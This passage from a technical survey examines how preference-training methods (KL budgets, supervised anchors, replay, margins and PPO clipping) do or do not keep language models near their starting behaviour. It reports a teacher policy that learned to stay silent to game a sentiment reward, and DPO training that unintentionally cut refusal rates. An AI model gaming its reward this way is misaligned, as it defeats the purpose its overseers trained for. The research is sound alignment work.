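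Their experiment used the Mixtral-8x7B base model as both the reference and the simulated student in a conversation. The trained policy played the teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because it no longer constrained the policy once the policy found a strategy with a high reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning. They therefore built the policy so that its total divergence from the reference over a 256-token episode could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

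With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counted as neutral. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the reference predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of transcript pairs, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

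The event bound held in these runs. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour nearly certain only if the reference already gave it a probability of at least about one in 44,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so they infer that the reference gave this behaviour too high a probability. The total budget matters more here than the average per token, which is less than 0.08 nats when 20 nats are spread over 256 tokens. When they lengthened the episodes without raising the total, silence became no less frequent, and under the 20-nat budget it became more frequent.

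The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their idealised predictor is unrealistic and that the results do not confirm that the best strategies for earning reward are usually simple. Silence was also a poor outcome but not a dangerous one. They propose a "pessimistic" reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns to it and asks for help when the explanations disagree. A model that stayed close to this reference would be guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted people, but nobody yet knows how to build such a reference efficiently. The problem also affects training without a reference policy, because a method that keeps a model near its starting point also keeps any unlikely behaviours the starting point allows.

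### Four questions for any source of conservatism

A small learning rate or a low-rank update may also come with a mathematical guarantee. We can compare it with the penalty's guarantee by asking the following about both.

1. **What quantity does it bound?** A limit on how far the parameters move is not a limit on KL divergence, and a limit on divergence can be weak protection against a rare event. One nat is enough to raise a one-in-a-million event to more than 9%.

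2. **On which inputs does the bound hold?** It may cover every prompt, the training prompts on average, or only the responses in a dataset. Value drift may appear on prompts that nobody thought to include.

3. **Under what assumptions?** The ratio cap needs bounded rewards, a correct gradient and training that reaches the optimum. The event bound needs only the divergence, so it applies equally to training without a reference policy.

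4. **With what known constants?** Yamamoto and Kawahara use Pinsker's inequality to limit the change in a model's stored knowledge to $L\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where $L$ measures how strongly that knowledge depends on the model's outputs. In their story experiment, average scores on six general benchmarks fell by only 0.008 during the preference stage, as the inequality would lead one to expect, although half the training data consisted of general examples meant to prevent forgetting. They give no value for $L$. Without one, the inequality cannot tell a developer how much knowledge a divergence of 1 nat puts at risk.

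## Adding a supervised loss on good answers

The SFT anchor is the supervised term in the four objectives that predate SimPO. It needs no frozen copy of the initial model, and some researchers treat it as a substitute for the KL penalty. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) write that it encourages the model to stay close to its supervised starting point, much as a KL term would. Whether it does depends on who wrote the good responses.

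### A pull towards the data

Let $D$ be the distribution that the good responses to a prompt come from. The supervised loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(D)$ measures how varied the data is and does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model. The formula does not include the initial model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the special case in which the initial model wrote the text. The loss then equals the forward KL, KL(initial || trained), plus a constant.

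With any other data, the anchor can change a model that would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose again that the initial model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and that 90% of the good responses are A. The anchor alone raises the probability of A to 0.9. A KL penalty cannot start such a change, because its gradient is zero while the trained model and the reference are identical.

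Zhao and colleagues kept their model close to the data used to train it in the supervised stage. If that stage fitted the data well, the initial model is close to the data, so this also keeps the model roughly close to its starting point. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) uses the same approximation to remove the reference policy, replacing the reverse KL penalty with a log-loss on the data used to train the reference.

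That replacement also reverses the order of the KL divergence, which changes what it protects. If a behaviour never occurs in the data and the divergence from the data to the model is $k$ nats, the two-group inequality from the previous section limits the behaviour's probability to $1 - e^{-k}$. This limit is 9.5% at 0.1 nats and 63% at 1 nat, whereas a reverse KL of 1 nat limits a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 9%. Like any forward KL, the anchor is better at preserving behaviours that the data contains. At 1 nat, a behaviour that makes up half the data must keep a probability of at least 3.5%.

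A limit on the distance from the initial model $\pi_0$ does follow from the anchor, but it is weak. Suppose training ends with the expected supervised loss no higher than it was at the start. The trained model is then at least as close to the data as the initial model was, and applying Pinsker's inequality twice gives, for any quantity $f$ between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

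The bound is vacuous once the data is 0.5 nats from the initial model. If another author's text differs from the model's by 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response is 20 nats away.

### Whose answers the methods use

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), who introduced CPO in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, explicitly aim to move the model toward the data. They start with the DPO loss and replace the reference with a uniform policy, which cancels out because it gives every response the same probability. To justify this, they prove that the simplified loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss whose reference is $\pi_w$, the ideal policy behind the winning responses. This reference is the policy they want to reach rather than the usual starting point. They then require $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to stay below a small constant, and this constraint becomes the supervised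 term.

Xu and colleagues worked on machine translation, starting from the model ALMA-13B-LoRA. For each sentence they collected translations from ALMA, GPT-4 and a human, and used two scoring models to select the best and the worst. For English and German, ALMA supplied 46% of the preference data, GPT-4 37% and humans 17%. For English and Czech, ALMA's share was 32%. A supervised loss on such data pulls the model partly towards GPT-4. Xu and colleagues had good reason not to use the human translations alone, since one of the scoring models rated ALMA's output above the human version in 73% of translations into English.

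The original SLiC-HF can anchor on responses other than the winning one. Zhao and colleagues tried two targets when training a model to summarise Reddit posts: the summaries from the supervised stage, and the best of eight summaries written by the initial model. The choice made little difference, as the trained model beat the human-written summaries 86.2% of the time with the first target and 85.5% with the second, judged by a ranking model.

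Neither target held the model near its starting point or near the data. The initial model's summaries averaged 23.6 words and the human ones 27.1, but after training the average was between 37 and 41 words. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, length kept growing throughout training, even though the anchor was active the whole time. People still chose a SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time in a four-way comparison.

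Meng and colleagues trained all their baselines on two kinds of data. Their Base settings used responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In their Instruct settings, the initial model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a scoring model picked the best as the winner and the worst as the loser. Whatever the scoring model prefers, the KL divergence of the best-of-five distribution from the initial model is at most $\ln 5 - 4/5$, or about 0.81 nats. A supervised loss on these winners therefore pulls the model towards a slightly improved version of the initial model, while the same loss on UltraFeedback pulls it towards responses the initial model didn't write.

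### A bad solution that the anchor removes

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a small example of what an anchor adds to a preference loss. There is one prompt with three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. The reference gives $a$ and $b$ the same probability, so those terms cancel and the DPO loss is

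$$\log\Big(1 + \big(\pi(b)/\pi(a)\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $\pi(b) = 0$ and $\pi(a) > 0$, so it does not determine how the model should divide probability between $a$ and $c$. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ leaves only one minimum, at $\pi(a) = 1$. Liu and colleagues combine DPO with an anchor and call the result regularized preference optimization (RPO).

| | $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ | Average true reward | Reverse KL from the reference (nats) |
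|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| DPO solution nearest the reference | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| RPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

The anchor rules out the first DPO solution, which is worse than the model it started from. It also rules out the DPO solution nearest the reference, and the one it selects is almost as far from the reference as the first. The improvement comes from which answers receive the probability rather than from staying closer to the reference.

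The example shows that one minimum of the loss is bad, but training may not reach it. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the score of $a$, lower that of $b$ and leave that of $c$ unchanged, so $a$ would end up with nearly all the probability. In a real network, responses share parameters, so probability can shift to responses outside the dataset. Liu and colleagues observed signs of this when they trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models. The log-probability of the winning responses fell steadily under DPO and stayed notably higher under RPO.

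### What the RPO theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues derive the anchor from a rule for coping with uncertain rewards. Many reward models fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and some of them greatly overrate responses that the data does not cover. The rule scores each policy with an unfavourable reward model, one chosen to fit the data reasonably well while giving that policy a low reward relative to a baseline policy. It then picks the policy with the best score, after subtracting a KL penalty towards a reference. Under technical conditions on the set of reward models, the problem reduces to

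$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets how much weight the rule puts on pessimism. If the baseline policy is the source of the winning responses, the second term is an ordinary SFT anchor.

Their theorem compares the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$. Let $J$ be the average true reward, $N$ the number of preference pairs and $R$ the largest possible reward. Set $\beta = 1/\sqrt N$ and let $\eta$ shrink at the same rate. Then, with high probability,

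$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota \;+\; 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

The quantity $\iota$ is the square root of the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward models, plus a small allowance for the chance of failure. The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ measures how large a reward model's error can be when comparing $\pi$ with the baseline, relative to its typical error on the dataset's pairs. It must be finite, which in practice means the dataset must contain the kind of responses $\pi$ would produce but need not cover anything else. In the three-response example, the single pair covers a policy that always produces $a$ but not one that produces $c$.

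The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. For language models, the constants are too large for the bound to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, a coverage coefficient of 1 and 60,000 pairs, the first term alone exceeds the range of the reward once there are more than about $e^{209}$ distinguishable reward models, and a network with billions of parameters can represent far more than that.

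Even with tighter constants, the theorem would not guarantee that the trained model stays close to its starting point, because it only bounds the loss of true reward. The KL divergence in the bound is that of the comparison policy, not the trained one. The theorem also requires a weaker penalty as data accumulates. At 60,000 pairs, $\beta$ is about 0.004, far too small for the ratio cap to constrain the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

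The DPO term in the loss also still contains a reference policy, so the result does not apply directly to SimPO or ORPO. It comes closer to covering CPO, because replacing the reference with the uniform policy of Xu and colleagues turns the RPO loss into CPO's. But the bound then contains the KL divergence from the comparison policy to the uniform one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this divergence is about 9 nats per token for a policy whose entropy is 1 nat per token. For responses of 100 tokens and 60,000 pairs, the divergence term adds more than 3 to the bound, while rewards range only from 0 to 1.

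Later theoretical work is still about reward. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the shortfall in true reward into reward estimation error, optimisation error and the regret from the sequence of policy updates. None of these measures distance from the initial model. There seems to be no useful bound on that distance for a reference-free loss with an anchor, except when the initial model wrote the anchor's data.

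### Mathematics scores with and without an anchor

The experiments of Meng and colleagues allow a comparison of anchors, though they were not designed for that purpose. Meng and colleagues trained four initial models with each method and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The preference data was meant to improve chat, so a fall in these scores is a capability loss. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. KTO, in the last row, learns from responses individually labelled good or bad and, like DPO, uses a reference policy.

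| Method | Mistral-Base, GSM8K | Mistral-Instruct, GSM8K | Llama-3-Base, GSM8K | Llama-3-Instruct, GSM8K | Llama-3-Instruct, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 | 26.0 |
| CPO (anchor) | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 | 28.9 |
| SLiC-HF (anchor) | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 | 26.9 |
| ORPO (anchor) | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 | 28.5 |
| RRHF (anchor) | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 | 31.3 |
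| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 | 44.7 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 33.1 |

On Llama-3-Instruct, the four anchored methods lost between 1 and 4 points, while DPO, which uses a reference policy, and SimPO, which doesn't, each lost more than 17. On this measure, having a reference mattered much less than having an anchor. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's mathematics scores largely to its supervised loss, and cite earlier work on why preference losses may harm mathematics in particular. A right and a wrong solution can differ in one token, as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" do, and a loss that only widens the gap between them may fail to make the right one more likely, which an anchor does directly.

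But the anchored methods had also learned less, and a method that changes the model very little will do little damage. Their win rates rose by 1 to 5 points, while DPO's rose by 14 and SimPO's by 19. CPO's loss weights help explain why it changed the model so little. A unit increase in the winning response's log-probability can lower the preference term by at most $\beta$, and it lowers the anchor term by $\lambda$. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, so the anchor pushed that log-probability up at least ten times as hard as the preference term did. Their CPO runs were therefore close to plain supervised fine-tuning, and in the Instruct settings the training text was the initial model's own best responses.

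The comparison is fairer on Mistral-Base, where ORPO and DPO had almost equal win rates, 14.7% and 15.1%, but ORPO scored 42.2 on GSM8K and DPO 21.8. That difference is hard to attribute to ORPO having learned less, although DPO did better on a second chat benchmark, Arena-Hard. KTO makes it harder to credit the supervised loss, since KTO scored 38.5 on GSM8K without one, with a win rate of 13.1%. ORPO also scored 14 points above the initial model, so the supervised loss happened to improve the model's mathematics rather than preserve it.

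By contrast, RRHF's mathematics score fell from 28.1 to 4.8 in the same setting, even though its loss includes a supervised term as an anchor. Meng and colleagues suggest general reasons for falls in mathematics, including the choice of data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch in the chat template at test time. A formatting problem probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because RRHF also lost 6 points on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. RRHF's ranking term is zero for any pair whose winner already has the higher average log-probability, so on those pairs only the supervised loss moved the model. That loss may have caused some of the damage, though no experiment isolates the cause.

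Anchors did not improve GSM8K scores for Mistral-Instruct. DPO scored 40.3, and every anchored method scored slightly lower. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the differences between methods on this model are too small to be meaningful.

Other evidence suggests that an anchor need not limit what a model learns. Liu and colleagues added one to DPO with $\eta$ at only 0.005 and kept DPO's other settings. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and stayed at about 15% for the other. In a separate run with a heavier, length-averaged anchor, the second model matched or beat plain DPO on mathematics, reasoning and coding tests. These runs show that an anchor can add to DPO, but they all kept the reference policy, so they don't show whether an anchor can replace it.

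### Replaying older text

An anchor on winning responses covers only the prompts in the preference dataset. Replay extends it by mixing in text from an earlier stage of training. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, used an objective of this kind. Jiang and colleagues describe it as the usual penalised reward plus a language-modelling term on pretraining text, with weight $\gamma$:

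$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The extra term was meant to reverse drops in performance on public language benchmarks. The objective already contained a KL penalty on the RLHF prompts, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the drops.

Very little replay can be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They used twelve kinds of text and let pretraining data make up between 0% and 5% of the mix. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in loss on pretraining text, which they fitted with the formula

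$$\text{rise in loss} = \frac{A\,S^{b}}{\big((1+Bp)\,M\big)^{a}} + E$$

Here $M$ is the number of parameters, $S$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $p$ the replayed fraction. The other letters are constants that differ between kinds of text. Larger models forget less, and larger fine-tuning sets cause more forgetting because training runs for longer before the model begins to overfit. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model bigger.

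Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough, but by their constants, the effect of that 1% varies between datasets. For a dataset of mathematics exercises, very unlike the pretraining text, $B$ is 9,135 and $a$ is 0.74, so 1% replay removes about 96% of the first term. For Wikipedia, which is much closer to the pretraining text, $B$ is 287 and $a$ is 0.53, so 1% removes about half. Replay does not remove $E$, roughly 0.05 nats, which they attribute to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one pretraining ended on. In one run, the 1% came to only about 600,000 tokens. When they limited the supply of pretraining text and fine-tuned for a long time, the model began to overfit the replayed text as well.

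Replay can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of a target domain. The right amount of replay helped as much as having 1.09 times the target data for code and 1.87 times for instruction following. The gain disappeared when the model had already seen most of the target data during pretraining. With 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. Meta has not released Llama's training data, so Kotha and Liang replayed public datasets that resemble it.

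Such substitutes may be less safe for old abilities, which Kotha and Liang did not measure. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tracked its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. They replayed either text the model had generated or public pretraining text from the OLMo 3 project, and trained on it with either an ordinary next-token loss or a KL penalty towards the initial model. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both sources. With the next-token loss, replaying OLMo text caused more forgetting than replaying nothing.

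The difference arises because the next-token loss trained the model to imitate OLMo's text, which Llama had not learned from in those proportions, while the KL penalty used that text only to compare the trained model with the initial one. On text generated by the initial model, the two losses have the same expected gradient. The next-token loss is noisier because it uses one sampled token at each position, while the KL penalty uses the initial model's probabilities for every possible token. A developer without the original data can therefore generate replay text from the initial model once and then discard the frozen copy.

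Their recipe used more than 1% replay text. By default, each replay batch was a quarter the size of the new-data batch, and in several experiments the replay loss had ten times the weight. Most of their models had fewer than 50 million parameters. They also found that a model with no spare capacity cannot learn without forgetting, whether training uses an explicit penalty or an anchor. They trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly in English, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on its own text. Whenever its Spanish improved, its English got worse. A model of the same kind that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English.

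These measurements concern knowledge and the prediction of ordinary text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, cites evidence that post-training also weakens instruction following, calibration and robustness across languages. Replayed documents are poorly suited to preserving behaviour that a chat model learned after pretraining, such as declining a dangerous request. Marek and colleagues generated replay text by giving Llama only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text such as research abstracts, a retelling of Cinderella and Python code. Such text contains few refusals, so the replay loss would hardly change if the model stopped refusing. To preserve this kind of behaviour, replay would need to include conversations in which the initial model wrote the replies.

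## Margins and clipping

Some methods limit how far a model moves by using a loss whose gradient shrinks or becomes zero once a probability has changed by a set amount. Preference losses do this with margins, and reinforcement learning does it with clipping. Both act on a ratio between two probabilities, but a model can move far from its starting point while that ratio stays small.

### Caps and targets

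The hinge loss in SLiC-HF, $\max(0,\;\delta-\ell_w+\ell_l)$, is zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by $\delta$. After that, only the method's supervised term acts on the pair. IPO's squared loss is $\big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$, where $\rho$ is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities and $\tau$ is a constant. It pulls $\rho$ back once $\rho$ exceeds $1/(2\tau)$. Both losses therefore cap the margin. SimPO has a target margin, $\gamma$, but its logistic loss, like DPO's, keeps pushing the margin wider after the model reaches that target.

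| Loss | Gap it acts on | Push to widen the gap | Beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF (hinge) | $\ell_w-\ell_l$ | 1 up to $\delta$, then 0 | No push |
| IPO (squared) | $\rho$ | $2\big(\frac{1}{2\tau}-\rho\big)$ | Pulls the gap back |
| SimPO (logistic) | $g=\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l$ | $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta g)$ | Weaker push, never zero |

SimPO's gradient weight is $\sigma(\gamma-\beta g)$. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, it is 0.5 at a gap $g$ of 0.5 nats per token and about 0.05 at a gap of 2. At a gap of 2, the winner's tokens are on average about seven times as probable as the loser's, and the loss is still widening the difference. Without $\gamma$, the two weights would be 0.27 and 0.02, so the margin increases the weight at every gap. The shrinking weight also slows training less than it appears to, because Meng and colleagues used Adam, which divides each step by a running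 average of recent gradient sizes. If the weights shrink on all pairs together, the steps shrink by less.

Tang and colleagues compared loss shapes on summarisation models, keeping a reference policy in every loss. When $\beta$ was large, the squared loss gave a lower KL divergence than the logistic loss, with the hinge loss in between. The losses barely differed when $\beta$ was small. With a suitable $\beta$, each loss reached about the same peak quality, as measured by an 11-billion-parameter preference model, at about the same divergence. A cap can therefore slow a model's drift, but choosing $\beta$ well had more effect on quality.

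A cap did not reliably protect other abilities either. Meng and colleagues trained their four initial models with IPO, trying values of $\tau$ that put the target for $\rho$ between 0.5 and 50 nats. On Llama-3-Base, IPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 46.3% to 22.7%, the largest drop for any method on that model. DPO, which has no cap, lowered it to 38.7%. On Llama-3-Instruct, IPO scored higher than DPO, at 58.2% compared with 49.8%.

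### Raising SimPO's margin

Meng and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on the Mistral-Base model. As $\gamma$ rose, the trained model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, giving the winner the higher average log-probability. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also spread out the distribution of gaps and lowered the average log-probability of the winning responses. Meng and colleagues report that this can eventually make the model degenerate, and they suggest a trade-off between ranking responses accurately and keeping their probabilities well calibrated.

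Some margin helped. Setting $\gamma$ to zero cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% on Mistral-Base, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct. The tuned values also differed widely, at 1.6 for Mistral-Base and 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct. The gradient weight falls to one half when the gap reaches $\gamma/\beta$, which for Mistral-Base is 0.8 nats per token, or 160 nats in total for two responses of 200 tokens each. A margin of this size does little to keep a model near its starting point, so listing $\gamma$ as regularisation is misleading without saying what it regularises.

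### The same gap in two different models

Even a true cap on the gap would not bound the model's drift. Suppose the initial model gives the winner and the loser a probability of 0.4 each, and all other responses share the remaining 0.2. A hinge loss with $\delta=\ln 2$ (about 0.69) is zero for both of the trained models below.

| | Winner | Loser | All other responses | Gap | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
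| Initial model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.43 |

IPO's loss is also zero for both models if its target is $\ln 2$. Model B now almost always gives a response that isn't in the data, and neither loss penalizes this. If the responses outside the data had started with a total probability of one in a million, the same final probabilities would put Model B about 13 nats from the initial model.

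Training can make the dataset's responses rarer even when the loss includes a reference policy, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) proves for DPO. The usual derivation of DPO starts from a KL penalty over all possible responses. The paper shows that the same loss follows from a penalty over only the responses in the dataset, and this second problem can have very different solutions. KL divergence is a sum of terms $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which are negative for responses that have become rarer. In the full sum, positive terms from other responses outweigh the negative ones. When the sum covers only the dataset's responses, each term is lowest when $\pi$ has fallen to $1/e$ of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so making those responses rarer, down to that point, lowers the supposed penalty.

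The best policy for the second problem gives every response in the data, including the winners, at most 37% of its original probability if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as any in it. This condition is likely to hold when the data has only two responses per prompt. The two problems share a loss, and the theorem does not establish which problem's optimum training approaches. Pipano and colleagues propose a different divergence, which is lowest at the reference probability. In the resulting loss, a winner that has lost half its probability gets twice the effective $\beta$. They report competitive quality and less displacement than with DPO.

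### Likelihood displacement

In real training, the probabilities of the winning and losing responses often both fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The preference loss goes down, but so does the average log-probability of the winning responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both winning and losing responses fell on test data after DPO.

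Razin and colleagues first trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt with two single-token answers, averaging results over ten such prompts. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. This displacement is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, such as the same word with a space in front, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to a much worse one.

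Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and scores each possible next token by the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector. A gradient step on the preference loss moves $h$ in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may be only weakly aligned with the preferred token's vector.

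A two-dimensional example shows the effect, with the vectors fixed at $(1,0)$ for "No", $(1.2,\,1)$ for "Never" and $(-1,0)$ for "Yes". Moving $h$ by "No" minus "Never", which is $(-0.2,\,-1)$, changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. If the three tokens start at 85%, 1% and 14%, five such moves leave "No" at 45%, "Yes" at 55% and "Never" near zero. The score gap between the winner, "No", and the loser, "Never", has still grown at every step, as the loss requires, because the score of "Never" fell faster.

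For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use the model's internal vectors to compute a similarity score for each pair of responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the winners always lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Training on pairs with low scores made the winners more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier suggestion for spotting harmful pairs, did not predict displacement.

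The most serious result is that DPO training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Each model generated two responses to each prompt. Refusals were marked as better than compliance, and a scoring model broke ties. The models already refused often, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on test prompts. The models' values drifted even though DPO's loss contains a reference policy and the responses came from the initial model.

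Adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusals further. A cap on the margin would probably not have helped, since Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they repeated the single-prompt experiments with IPO.

Researchers disagree about how much displacement comes from individual pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on a single pair raised the winner's probability, and suggests that displacement arises when gradients from related pairs interfere. The single-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without this interference, although Razin and colleagues also prove that additional pairs can make it worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies blame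 pairs with similar responses but measure similarity in different ways. It adds that displacement is especially risky in mathematics, where few of the possible responses are correct.

Lower probability for the winners does not always indicate damage. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. In the third round, the winners' log-probability was about −166 with their version of DPO and −126 with an added supervised term, but the term lowered final accuracy. The term did help when the initial model had received very little training on the task.

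*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) offers a reason why quality can improve while winning responses become less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the worst-affected token in a response had typically lost about 10 nats. A 10-nat loss on one token makes a 200-token response about 22,000 times less likely but lowers its average log-probability per token by only 0.05 nats, so the model may still write almost the same text.

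They add a penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability near its original level:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{p_w+p_l}{p_w^{\mathrm{ref}}+p_l^{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is again $e^{\bar\ell}$, and the superscript marks values under the reference policy. The table gives the average change from the initial model, in percentage points, over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | DPO | DPO with penalty | SimPO | SimPO with penalty |
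|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.3 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −2.8 | −1.0 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −4.8 |

The penalty helped DPO on all three models but SimPO on only one. On OLMo, SimPO had worked best at the smallest learning rate and margin that Im and colleagues tried. The penalised version changed the model more, which improved its chat scores but worsened its results on these tests. The penalty also brings a reference policy back into SimPO, so these results do not show that a reference-free loss can prevent displacement.

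### What clipping limits

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, limits change in a different way, and GRPO inherits its method. Let $k$ be the current model's probability for a sampled token divided by the probability under the snapshot that generated it. Let $A$ be the advantage, which is positive if the response did better than expected. For each token, training maximises

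$$\min\big(kA,\;\mathrm{clip}(k,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising when $k$ passes 1.2, and the token's gradient becomes zero. If it is negative, the same happens when $k$ drops below 0.8.

Clipping removes the incentive to move $k$ outside the range, but it does not keep $k$ inside. Updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can push $k$ past the limit, and clipping does not bring it back. The first update on each batch starts with $k=1$ for every token, so clipping does not affect that update. Clipping therefore has no effect in a run that makes only one update per batch before drawing new samples.

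Even if every ratio stayed within the range, small changes could compound as the snapshot moves. A token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 per round is about 6 times as likely after 10 rounds and 9,000 times as likely after 50. A token that started at one in a million would reach nearly 1% after 50 rounds and could become almost certain after 76. The limit also applies to each token separately, so if all 200 tokens of a response become 1.2 times as likely, the whole response becomes about $7\times10^{15}$ times as likely in a single round. Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples often stays well inside these worst cases, but for reasons other than clipping.

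### References that move

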